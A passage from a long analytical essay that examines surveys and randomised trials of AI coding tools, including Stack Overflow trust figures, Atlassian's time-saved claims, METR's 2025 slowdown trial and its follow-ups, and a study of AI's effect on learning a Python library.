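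The 33% figure for trust includes people who don't use AI tools. Almost as many people answered the trust question (33,244) as the question about use (33,662), and about 21% of those who answered the question about use didn't use AI tools. Even if none of these non-users trusted AI, no more than about 42% of users could have. The ten-point fall is therefore reliable only if Stack Overflow also asked non-users about trust in 2024.

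Use can rise while trust falls. Reluctant developers may start using AI because their employer expects it, and anyone who reads a lot of AI code will see a lot of mistakes. Two-thirds of respondents had run into solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". But in a smaller poll described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), daily users were less likely than weekly users to say that a lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI (38% compared with 47%). Using AI more may build trust, or people who already trust it may choose to use it more.

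The 2026 edition doesn't show whether trust has continued to fall, because the reported questions are different. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*, a Japanese article on the results, says that nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. A developer could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can check it" in 2026 without changing their mind. According to Our World in Data, the question about use also changed, from AI tools in the development process to AI tools or agents in a person's role at work.

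Other surveys report very different levels of trust. Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders in April and May. It reports that four-fifths of them used agents every day and 85.5% trusted agents' output at least somewhat. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). The two results can both be true, because someone who trusts AI "somewhat" doesn't trust it fully, but each company published the figure that suits its product.

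Sonar's survey is more useful for showing that people rely on tools they don't trust. In it, 52% of respondents didn't always check AI code before committing it. At most 4% fully trusted the code, so at least 48% neither fully trusted it nor always checked it first. Some of them may have checked it later, before release. In Coddy's survey, though, 71% said they had at least once shipped AI-generated code they didn't fully understand.

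People can also plan to use AI more without thinking highly of its code. *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Looi, 2026) surveyed 147 professional developers through personal email and social media and sorted them statistically into three groups. The "Pragmatists" were as keen to increase their use as the "Enthusiasts" (4.51 and 4.49 on a five-point scale), but they rated AI's effect on code quality at 3.40, compared with 4.69 among the Enthusiasts and 3.66 in the "Cautious" group. The sample is small and Looi used these same answers to form the groups, so the exact gaps don't mean much.

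In JetBrains' survey of 28,945 developers, 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than what they would have written themselves, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience, IT之家 reports. Even 47% is high for people judging their own craft, and it suggests that developers who distrust AI's accuracy often still think well of its code.

### Atlassian's fall in hours saved

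The project-management software company Atlassian asks developers how much time AI saves them. The share reporting savings of ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* and InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). (ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* gives the 2026 figure as 25%.) The question measures how much developers believe AI helps them. That belief probably goes together with liking the tools, but the question doesn't measure liking or whether developers can stop using them.

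The samples aren't clearly comparable. Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025), produced with Wakefield Research, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers. The 2026 survey covered 1,155 individual contributors and 405 managers and other leaders. With samples of this size, a 42-point fall is too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect a change in the kind of people who answered.

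Earlier results from the same series are another reason for caution. In Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, the share of developers saving any time with AI jumped from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. AI tools did improve that year, but it's hard to believe that nearly all the developers who had been saving no time began to save some. Some of that jump, and some of the later fall, probably comes from changes in the sample or the questions.

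The 68% also looks too high. Atlassian wrote about the 2025 results that developers spent only 16% of their time coding, which is 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. To save ten hours on coding alone, they would have had to do 16.4 hours of work in 6.4, a speedup of about 2.6x. AI can also save time on searching and writing documents, so saving ten hours is possible, but it would be surprising if two-thirds of developers had done so by 2025.

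Part of the fall may still be real. In the 2026 survey, 49% of developers spent four or more hours a week managing AI tools, and 65% spent time correcting unsatisfactory output. A developer who saves ten hours but spends four of them managing the AI has a net saving of six, and so drops out of the ten-hour group even if the tool is no worse than before. Even so, according to IT Masters Mag, 87% of respondents said AI helped them deliver faster, and 80% said it let them get more done without working longer hours.

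The survey also suggests that some heavy use may come from workplace expectations rather than compulsion. About 41% of developers said they sometimes used AI more than they needed to because they felt it was expected of them, and 60% said their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity. A survey that only counts hours of use can't distinguish these developers from those who can't stop using the tool.

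### Fatigue and heavier workloads

"AI brain fry", mental overload from intensive AI use, is a form of harm that developers can experience without being dependent on AI. They may be glad to stop. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), a French article on the State of Devs survey, lists it among the problems that several studies have linked to heavy use, along with a feeling of addiction and poorer learning. Brain fry resembles the brain fog that Boykis described after a session with an agent.

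UC Berkeley researchers who observed workers at a US technology company have described how this kind of overload could build up. According to their preliminary findings, published in Harvard Business Review and summarised by LeadDev, enthusiastic AI users took on more work, worked faster and did more things at once. They sent prompts during lunch and in short gaps between tasks, and started agents just before leaving their desks, so their days had fewer real pauses. Engineers ran several agents in parallel and revived tasks they had put off. They also had to coach colleagues from other departments who had taken up vibe coding, and review their code.

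The Berkeley researchers concluded that this could lead to burnout once the excitement wore off. Watching people at work avoids some of the problems of asking them about it afterwards, but the researchers observed only one company, and if it was busy or growing, its workloads might have risen without AI. The findings are also mainly about how much work people took on, so they don't establish whether someone who sends a prompt at lunch is unable to stop or just wants the answer soon.

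Many developers report fatigue in wellbeing surveys, but the surveys can't show how much of it comes from AI. The State of Devs survey ran from 5 July to 5 September 2026 and had 5,463 respondents. Of these, 1,595 reported trouble sleeping and 1,479 reported trouble switching off outside office hours. The share who had experienced burnout at some point in their careers was 62%, the same as the year before. This is only weak evidence that AI has done no harm, because one bad year would barely change the answers to a question about a whole career.

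The survey also asked whether AI had improved people's mental state, and about 46% said it hadn't. Many of them may have noticed no effect, so the figure doesn't measure harm. Opinions of AI leaned positive, with 2,422 of 4,866 respondents in favour and 1,914 against.

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 45.1% of respondents called themselves "complacent" in their jobs, and 21.1% of this group gave burnout or fatigue as the main reason, according to TechRadar. This is a little under one in ten of all respondents. The question was about satisfaction with the job as a whole, so the figures don't separate fatigue caused by AI agents from fatigue caused by other parts of the job, such as meetings.

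### Evening and weekend commits

Developers' reports of working late are hard to interpret too. The software company Harness found that 96% of developers worked evenings or weekends several times a month because of software releases, according to ITPro. When nearly everyone says yes, the answers can't show whether AI users work late more than others do.

Records of when developers commit (save) their work don't depend on memory. LeadDev reports that Multitudes, which analyses engineering teams' data, tracked more than 500 developers and found a 19.6% rise in commits outside their usual schedule among those using AI tools. This is consistent with Coddy's survey, in which 43% kept coding after they had planned to stop. Neither company used the other's respondents or methods.

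More commits in the evening don't necessarily mean more hours, though. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers using AI released more software but also worked longer, and higher output alone would raise the number of commits at every time of day. Suppose a developer went from 100 commits a month, 20 of them in the evening, to 130, with 24 in the evening. Evening commits would have risen by 20%, but their share of the total would have fallen from 20% to about 18%. Agents can also make commits themselves, so a job started before dinner may produce a commit at nine, after the developer has stopped working.

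Time records from other workers show a similar pattern. ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, examined the activity of 163,638 employees in many kinds of job between January 2023 and December 2025. According to LeadDev, the company attributed to AI a 46% increase in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58% increase on Sundays. The added time could still be small. If the average employee had worked 20 minutes on a Saturday, a 46% increase would add about nine minutes. LeadDev cautions that it isn't clear how much of the extra work comes from the technology and how much from changes in business culture.

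Neither set of records shows why people worked. A late commit could come from someone who can't stop, is having fun or has a deadline to meet. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask developers each afternoon when they planned to finish and compare their answers with the time of their last prompt.

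## The 2025 trial in which developers felt faster but were slower

Surveys like Atlassian's record how much time developers believe AI saves them. METR's trial, which used the AI tools of February to June 2025, compared this kind of belief with measured times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards, the same developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. This difference between the reported and measured effects of AI on the same work is a perception gap.

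The tools were early by today's standards. Most developers used Cursor, which by then included an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out.

### How the trial worked

METR recruited people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and participants had worked on theirs for five years and made about 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR therefore trained everyone in Cursor's basic functions on a 30-minute call and later sent tips to people who were missing easy improvements.

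Each developer listed work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split large jobs into tasks of about two hours or less. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

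The tasks were fixed before the coin flip, so the job was the same with or without AI. Studies that count commits or lines of code can overstate productivity, because a developer with AI may write wordier code or split one change into three without getting more done. In earlier experiments with fixed tasks, AI made people 21% and 56% faster, but the tasks were artificial exercises such as writing a very basic web server.

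Developers logged the time they spent on each task before submitting the code for review, and then the time they spent on any changes the reviewer wanted. They didn't count time spent waiting for the reviewer. The "measured" times are also self-reports, but they didn't require anyone to guess how long the work would have taken another way. The developers also recorded their screens. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on video length and 24% based on the developers' logs.

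### Where the 19% comes from

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%. But chance had put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

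T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. β is the difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. Logarithms make the effect proportional, so going from 10 minutes to 12 counts the same as going from 100 to 120. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives the 19% slowdown.

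METR puts the 95% confidence interval at +2% to +39%, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to a very large one. The central estimate changed little when Becker and colleagues varied the analysis. It was 20% when they left out 25 early tasks randomised by a different method. For tasks that no one had reviewed by the end of the trial, they had to estimate the time later changes would take. Assumptions that strongly favoured one side or the other gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

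The gap is easier to see on a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 (range 102 to 139) |

So developers expected to save 24 minutes, later believed they had saved 20, and actually lost 19. The outside experts, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, were further off. METR had told them how the trial worked, which projects were in it and how experienced the developers were, and had offered them up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate answer.

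The developers' predicted times correlated fairly well with the times they logged (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also seem to have ranked the tasks about right by how much AI would help, though they overestimated the savings overall. They were no slower with AI on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown was worst where they had forecast the smallest savings.

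About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the individual figures are very uncertain because each developer did around 15 tasks. According to DX's *Unpacking METR's findings*, one of the four who were faster was Quentin Anthony, who leads model training at the AI company Zyphra. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that he took 38% less time with AI.

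### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. They stress that the trial was too small to test each reason separately, so these findings are only suggestive.

Developers lost time most directly to unreliable output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and a rejected change still takes time to request, read and test. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before deleting everything and writing the code himself. Three-quarters of developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.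 On a 119-minute task, that comes to 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting, not counting the time spent writing prompts. They spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but evidently that didn't save enough time to make up for the added work.

Philipp Burckhardt, a participant who works on stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing, had both kinds of experience. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he describes asking Cursor's agent to write rules that automatically check code against the project's standards. It wrote one rule almost perfectly on the first attempt. On another, it made repeated attempts without progress, and he kept prompting it when he should have thrown the code away.

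The developers' knowledge of their own projects also left AI less room to help. Before the coin flip decided whether they could use AI, they rated how familiar they were with each type of task, and the slowdown was larger on the familiar ones. The timing of the ratings makes this better evidence than most of the other factors have, although METR only collected them for the later half of the tasks. The developers were more positive about AI on unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) thought AI had saved him three hours, though this trial gives reason to doubt such estimates.

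Two more factors concern the projects. Developers said that AI coped badly with large, complicated code, sometimes editing unrelated parts of a file, and that it lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older programs would keep working. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. The evidence for both factors comes mainly from developers' comments, and also from the contrast with earlier experiments in which AI did help on small, new projects.

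The last of the five factors, over-optimism, helps explain why developers kept choosing to use AI, while bad suggestions and slow checking explain why using it took longer. AI was optional even on the tasks that allowed it. If developers had known that it was slowing them down, and had cared only about time, they would have stopped using it, and the measured effect would have been close to zero. Over-optimism doesn't explain why they were over-optimistic in the first place, or why weeks of experience didn't correct them.

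### Why the developers didn't notice

Becker and colleagues measured the perception gap carefully but didn't test any explanation for it. Part of the reason for the gap is probably that no single developer had enough information to detect the slowdown, since software tasks vary a lot in length and each person did only about 15. If one developer's tasks varied as much as those in the whole trial, the uncertainty in that developer's result would be about four times as large as for all 246 tasks, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks and √(246/15) is about 4. Even with perfect records and the same regression, a developer could then have measured a true slowdown of 19% as anything from 36% less time to more than twice as much.

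This explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but random noise can't explain why their errors leaned towards a speedup, whereas prior belief can. They expected a 24% time saving and, after an experience that was hard to interpret, estimated 20%, so they seem to have kept most of what they already believed. The exit survey may have encouraged this by asking for one number covering all their tasks (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow) without telling them to work it out from their logs.

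Burckhardt, who had estimated a speedup of 20% to 30%, offers an explanation based on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while finding and correcting its subtle mistakes takes a few minutes here and there and is easier to forget. He still thinks AI sped up parts of his work, such as when it wrote a command in a rarely used tool and saved him from rereading the manual, but he accepts that it may have slowed him down overall. His explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after learning the result, and nobody has checked it against what participants remembered.

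Some developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. But a third noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues list "trading speed for ease" among the factors whose role they couldn't determine. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that misjudged speed was the only reason, and suggest that the developers were getting something of real value from it. Knowingly giving up some speed for comfort isn't a mistake, but it wouldn't explain why a developer who did so reported being faster.

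Anthony's explanation is closer to the slot-machine comparison that other developers have made. In IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, he calls language models "a big dopamine shortcut button" that may solve a whole problem at once, and asks whether people keep pressing it even when the chance of that is 1%. This may explain why people keep prompting, but it explains less well why they later remember working faster, unless they mainly remember the rare successes.

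### Objections to the slowdown

Most criticism of the trial concerns the 19% slowdown. The statistical objection is that 16 people are too few for the error bars to mean much. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, calls the error bars "made up" and objects to the term "randomized controlled trial" because there was no control group and all 16 people worked under both conditions. But having people act as their own controls is a normal design, and Burckhardt points out that it prevents differences between people from producing the result, since a fast typist or an expert on the project is equally fast or expert in both conditions.

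Recht's doubt about the error bars is a stronger objection. The usual interval treats the tasks as the units, so it doesn't account for how other developers would have fared. Becker and colleagues tried several other methods, and most gave similar intervals, but one that also allowed for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider one. The usual interval starts at only +2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero. The trial is good evidence that these developers got no large speedup, but weaker evidence that they were slower at all. Burckhardt calculates that a result like this would have been astronomically unlikely if the true effect had been the 40% speedup experts predicted.

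The most popular objection is that the developers lacked practice with AI tools. Willison (2025) suggested in a blog post that these tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect and that the developers in the trial were still at the start of it. He noted that 56% had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience had been faster with AI. That last piece of evidence no longer holds, because a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and adding his tasks to the experienced group reduces its speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

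Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, sent Willison a longer reply. He argued that inexperience can't explain why this trial came out differently from earlier experiments, which had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools. More than 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill before anyone knew the result. He added that experienced users might show a larger speedup partly because their work without AI had got worse. But he granted that some skills may only appear after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial couldn't test.

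Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which also counts against the objection. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an essay that considers inexperience by far the strongest counterargument, accepts that it has to explain this result, since people on a steep learning curve should improve quickly. Improvement could begin only after 50 hours, but nothing in the trial supports that.

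There is little disagreement about the role of familiar code. Becker and colleagues think it contributed to the slowdown, and say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. The familiarity of the code and the age of the models both limit where the 19% figure applies, but neither makes it wrong. One of the people IBM interviewed said the Claude 4 models were already far better than the ones in the trial, and METR began a follow-up trial with newer tools in August 2025.

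The experiment may also have changed how people worked. Burckhardt says that recording his screen and timing one task at a time locked him into "supervision mode", in which he watched the agent instead of turning to something else. He later switched to Claude Code and now leaves it to work in the background. METR's rules did allow developers to work on several tasks at once, and some did. Burckhardt also admits he was overeager to use AI wherever he could, and several other developers said that being in a study led them to overuse it. Developers who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible were slowed down more than those who used it as they normally would, but the difference wasn't conclusive.

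Developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. But they were paid this way with and without AI, so hourly pay could cause a slowdown only if they dawdled more when they had AI. METR decided against paying a bonus per task because developers might have cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces.

The trial also judged AI by time alone. IBM's article mentions a framework for measuring developers' productivity that also includes satisfaction, communication and performance. The extra 19% of time might have been worthwhile if AI had led to better or more ambitious work, but Becker and colleagues found little sign of this. The quality of the code looked similar in both conditions. Reviewers' comments led to slightly more extra work with AI (an average of 15 minutes, compared with 9 without it), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers wrote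 47% more code with AI relative to the forecast length of the task, but this too could be due to chance. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others, whereas we would expect a larger one if the extra time had gone into more ambitious work. A much better test than time would be the further study Burckhardt would like to see, in which experts review the code without knowing whether AI helped to write it, and someone tracks how easy it is to maintain.

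### How far to trust the perception gap

The gap between perceived and measured speed holds up against most of these objections. If the critics of the statistics are right and the true effect was zero, developers who reported a 20% saving were still wrong by 20 percentage points. If the slowdown was 2%, the bottom of METR's interval, they were wrong by 22. In a post on how it communicated the findings, METR (2025) says that the evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and that the gap seems likely to generalise to more settings. It considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but chose to report the slowdown instead because it was confident in the measurement and because playing down a result that conflicted with its other research would have been misleading.

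The developers' familiarity with their code doesn't obviously weaken the finding that they misjudged their speed, either. They knew their projects well enough to predict how long tasks would take, so they should have been unusually good at judging how AI affected their speed. Developers working in unfamiliar code have less to compare with and may make larger errors, though not necessarily in the same direction.

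Inexperience matters more here. Someone new to a tool may be more impressed by it, and may judge it more accurately after a year. The trial can't rule this out, since most developers had used Cursor for only a few dozen hours by the end. The objection about time applies differently. The exit survey asked specifically about time, but developers who had enjoyed the work or felt less tired may instead have answered a vaguer question about whether AI had helped. If so, part of the gap comes from how they understood the question, and a better question could shrink it.

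The main weakness is that the gap between developers' estimates after using AI and their measured speed rests on a single answer from each of 16 people. All of them had agreed to give up AI on about half their tasks, which heavier users might have refused to do. The economists and machine-learning experts were wrong in the same direction, but they were predicting the result of an experiment, so their forecasts don't test whether people can judge their own speed. The size of the gap also depends on how much time AI actually saves. On a small new project, AI might save 30% of the time and a developer might estimate 35%, a gap of only five points. The trial is a good reason to question developers' estimates of time saved, but it doesn't show that other developers overestimate by the same 40 points.

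## Later trials: developers who would not work without AI, and effects on skill

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more developers and newer AI tools. By February 2026, the results suggested that AI was now saving some time, but METR had decided the results were unreliable. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and many who did take part didn't submit some of the tasks they wanted to use AI for.

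### The second trial's results

The design was much like the first trial's, and a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Ten of the 57 developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The median developer had ten years' experience, and the data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

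| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result is firm evidence that AI saved time. The returning developers' result is a large change from the first trial's slowdown, but it comes from only ten people. The new developers' interval is narrower, and makes an average saving much above 15% unlikely on the tasks they submitted. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Still, it's a little surprising that the new developers gained less, because AI should help more on small, new projects than on the large, old ones in the first trial.

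### Tasks that never reached the trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they distrust these figures. More developers than before declined to join, and in surveys 30% to 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being randomly assigned to do it without AI would be so painful.

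Withholding tasks like these makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 60% on another 40, and that all 100 would take equally long without AI. The true average saving is (60 × 10% + 40 × 60%)/100, or 30%. If the developer withholds half of the second group, METR would measure a saving of (60 × 10% + 20 × 60%)/80, or 22.5%. If the developer withholds all 40, the measured saving falls to 10%. Randomising the remaining tasks doesn't correct this selection effect, because the withheld tasks are never part of the trial. Developers who stay out of the trial cause the same problem if they gain most from AI.

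Similar arithmetic limits how much the missing tasks could raise the estimate. The new developers' measured saving was 4%. If the missing tasks made up a fifth of the work and AI would have saved 60% on them, the true saving would be about 15%. If AI would have saved 90% on them, as on the job that takes two hours instead of 20, it would be about 21%. Even at 90%, nearly three-quarters of the work would have to be missing for the average speedup to reach 3x, a saving of 67%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. The trial is therefore compatible with a fairly large average gain for this group, but hard to reconcile with the biggest speedups that developers report, except for a few individuals.

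All of this assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. An independent reanalysis of METR's published data tested this using the forecasts developers had made before the coin flip. Overall, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was about 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. However, the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error.

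The estimated differences between developers were larger. The developer who gained most saved about 25%, according to a model that pulls each person's result towards the group average because most people completed only a few tasks. The reanalysis also made a deliberately generous guess at the effect of selection. It assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data. On those assumptions, the overall saving was about 20%. This can't correct METR's estimate, since nobody knows how long the missing tasks took, but it roughly indicates how far a plausible amount of selection could move it.

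Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one completed no tasks without it. If developers mostly give up on tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. METR's adjustment for forecast length can account for tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for those that proved harder than expected.

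Developers who did something else while an agent worked also had difficulty recording their time. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, works on an unrelated task for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI made it take 20% longer from start to finish but cut the developer's own time on it by 60%. This problem can distort the result in either direction, depending on which minutes the developer records, whereas withheld tasks nearly always hide some of AI's benefit.

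METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true benefit. Based partly on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. That seems right, because the people most likely to say that AI had transformed their work were also the most likely to be missing from the data.

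### Trials in which everyone uses AI

METR listed several possible changes to its design, including shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which should reduce refusals. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none, so that nobody could withhold only the tasks they wanted AI for. But developers who dislike giving up AI for half their tasks will dislike giving it up for all of them even more, and differences between developers would make the results less precise.

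The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a study in which nobody has to work without AI. Researchers would estimate how long a task would take by hand, then time an engineer doing it with the latest agent. The post's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours by hand. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000. The 80-hour estimate could be badly wrong without affecting comparisons between models. If similar engineers build the interpreter in four hours with one model and two with the next, they work twice as fast with the second, whatever the true time by hand.

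*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot that METR ran in November 2026 to compare two Anthropic models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8x.

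This design avoids most of the second trial's problems. Participants didn't have to give up AI, so they had less reason to refuse, and they couldn't withhold a task that METR had chosen. Counting active human time also makes it clearer how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone. But if Fable 5 ran for longer between instructions, some of the human time it saved may have required more computing or a longer wait.

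The 1.8x figure comes from one task with an unusually clear measure of success, the script's running time, which most programming work lacks. It also describes how quickly people reached a given result, so it doesn't mean their results would be 1.8 times as good after the same eight hours. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had saved no time on this task, working with Fable 5 would be 1.8x faster than working by hand, but if Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, it would be 3.6x faster.

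### Why developers refused

A developer's refusal to work without AI could result from lower pay rather than dependence. A developer who submits the task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without has an equal chance of either, so they should expect to spend 11 hours on it, nine more than if they had stayed out of the trial. At $50 an hour, the trial would pay them $550 on average, or about $61 for each extra hour. At the old rate of $150, they would get about $183 for each extra hour. Someone who values an hour at $100 would therefore have submitted the task in the first trial and withheld it in the second, even if they felt the same about AI.

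Lower pay also discourages developers from submitting some tasks more than others. If AI cuts a job only from ten hours to nine, submitting it adds half an hour on average to the developer's work and earns them $475, so it's worth doing even at the lower rate. The pay cut would mainly remove tasks where developers expect AI to help most. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that lower pay contributed. Since the tools and the pay changed together, the trial can't separate their effects.

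Refusing to work without AI may also be a sound judgement of what it is worth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers on what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But nobody had to make the trade, and the answers depend on the same beliefs about AI's benefits that lead developers to refuse. Those beliefs may be wrong, as they were in the first trial. Mistaken beliefs can also persist when developers withhold tasks, because those who never do a certain kind of task by hand don't find out how long it would take.

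The developers' own explanations suggest mixed motives. One developer from the first trial was torn about joining the second, because they wanted to help but "really like[d] using AI". Another compared doing too much by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who prefers a car can still walk, and is usually right that the car is faster. It would be more worrying if developers had lost the ability to work without AI, or wouldn't do it even for more money than their time was worth. Paying participants more, as METR is considering, would help to test the second possibility.

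Losing the ability to work by hand would also change what a speedup means, as Rush pointed out after the first trial. Suppose a task took a developer 100 minutes by hand in early 2025. After a year with agents, they are out of practice and need 110 minutes by hand, or 90 with AI. A trial would show AI saving them 18%, but they need only 10% less time than they did in early 2025. The rest of the measured saving comes from their becoming slower by hand.

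Many people use AI even when they have agreed not to. Shen and Tamkin had this problem in early pilots for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a trial on learning to code. In the first pilot, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The participants were online workers doing a short paid job, so many may just have wanted to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

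### Learning a new library with and without AI

AI can weaken people's skills by letting old ones fade or by stopping them from learning new ones. Shen and Tamkin's trial tested the second effect. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for harm. They registered their plan and marking scheme in advance.

The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year and had at least tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One printed a message every second while other functions ran,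 and the other fetched records and handled the missing ones.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and write a full solution if they asked. The other half had instructions and examples but no AI. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. They knew a quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin had told them to finish the programs as fast as they could.

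According to Anthropic, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group got about a quarter fewer marks. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would appear about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would have beaten about 23% of those who worked without it. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

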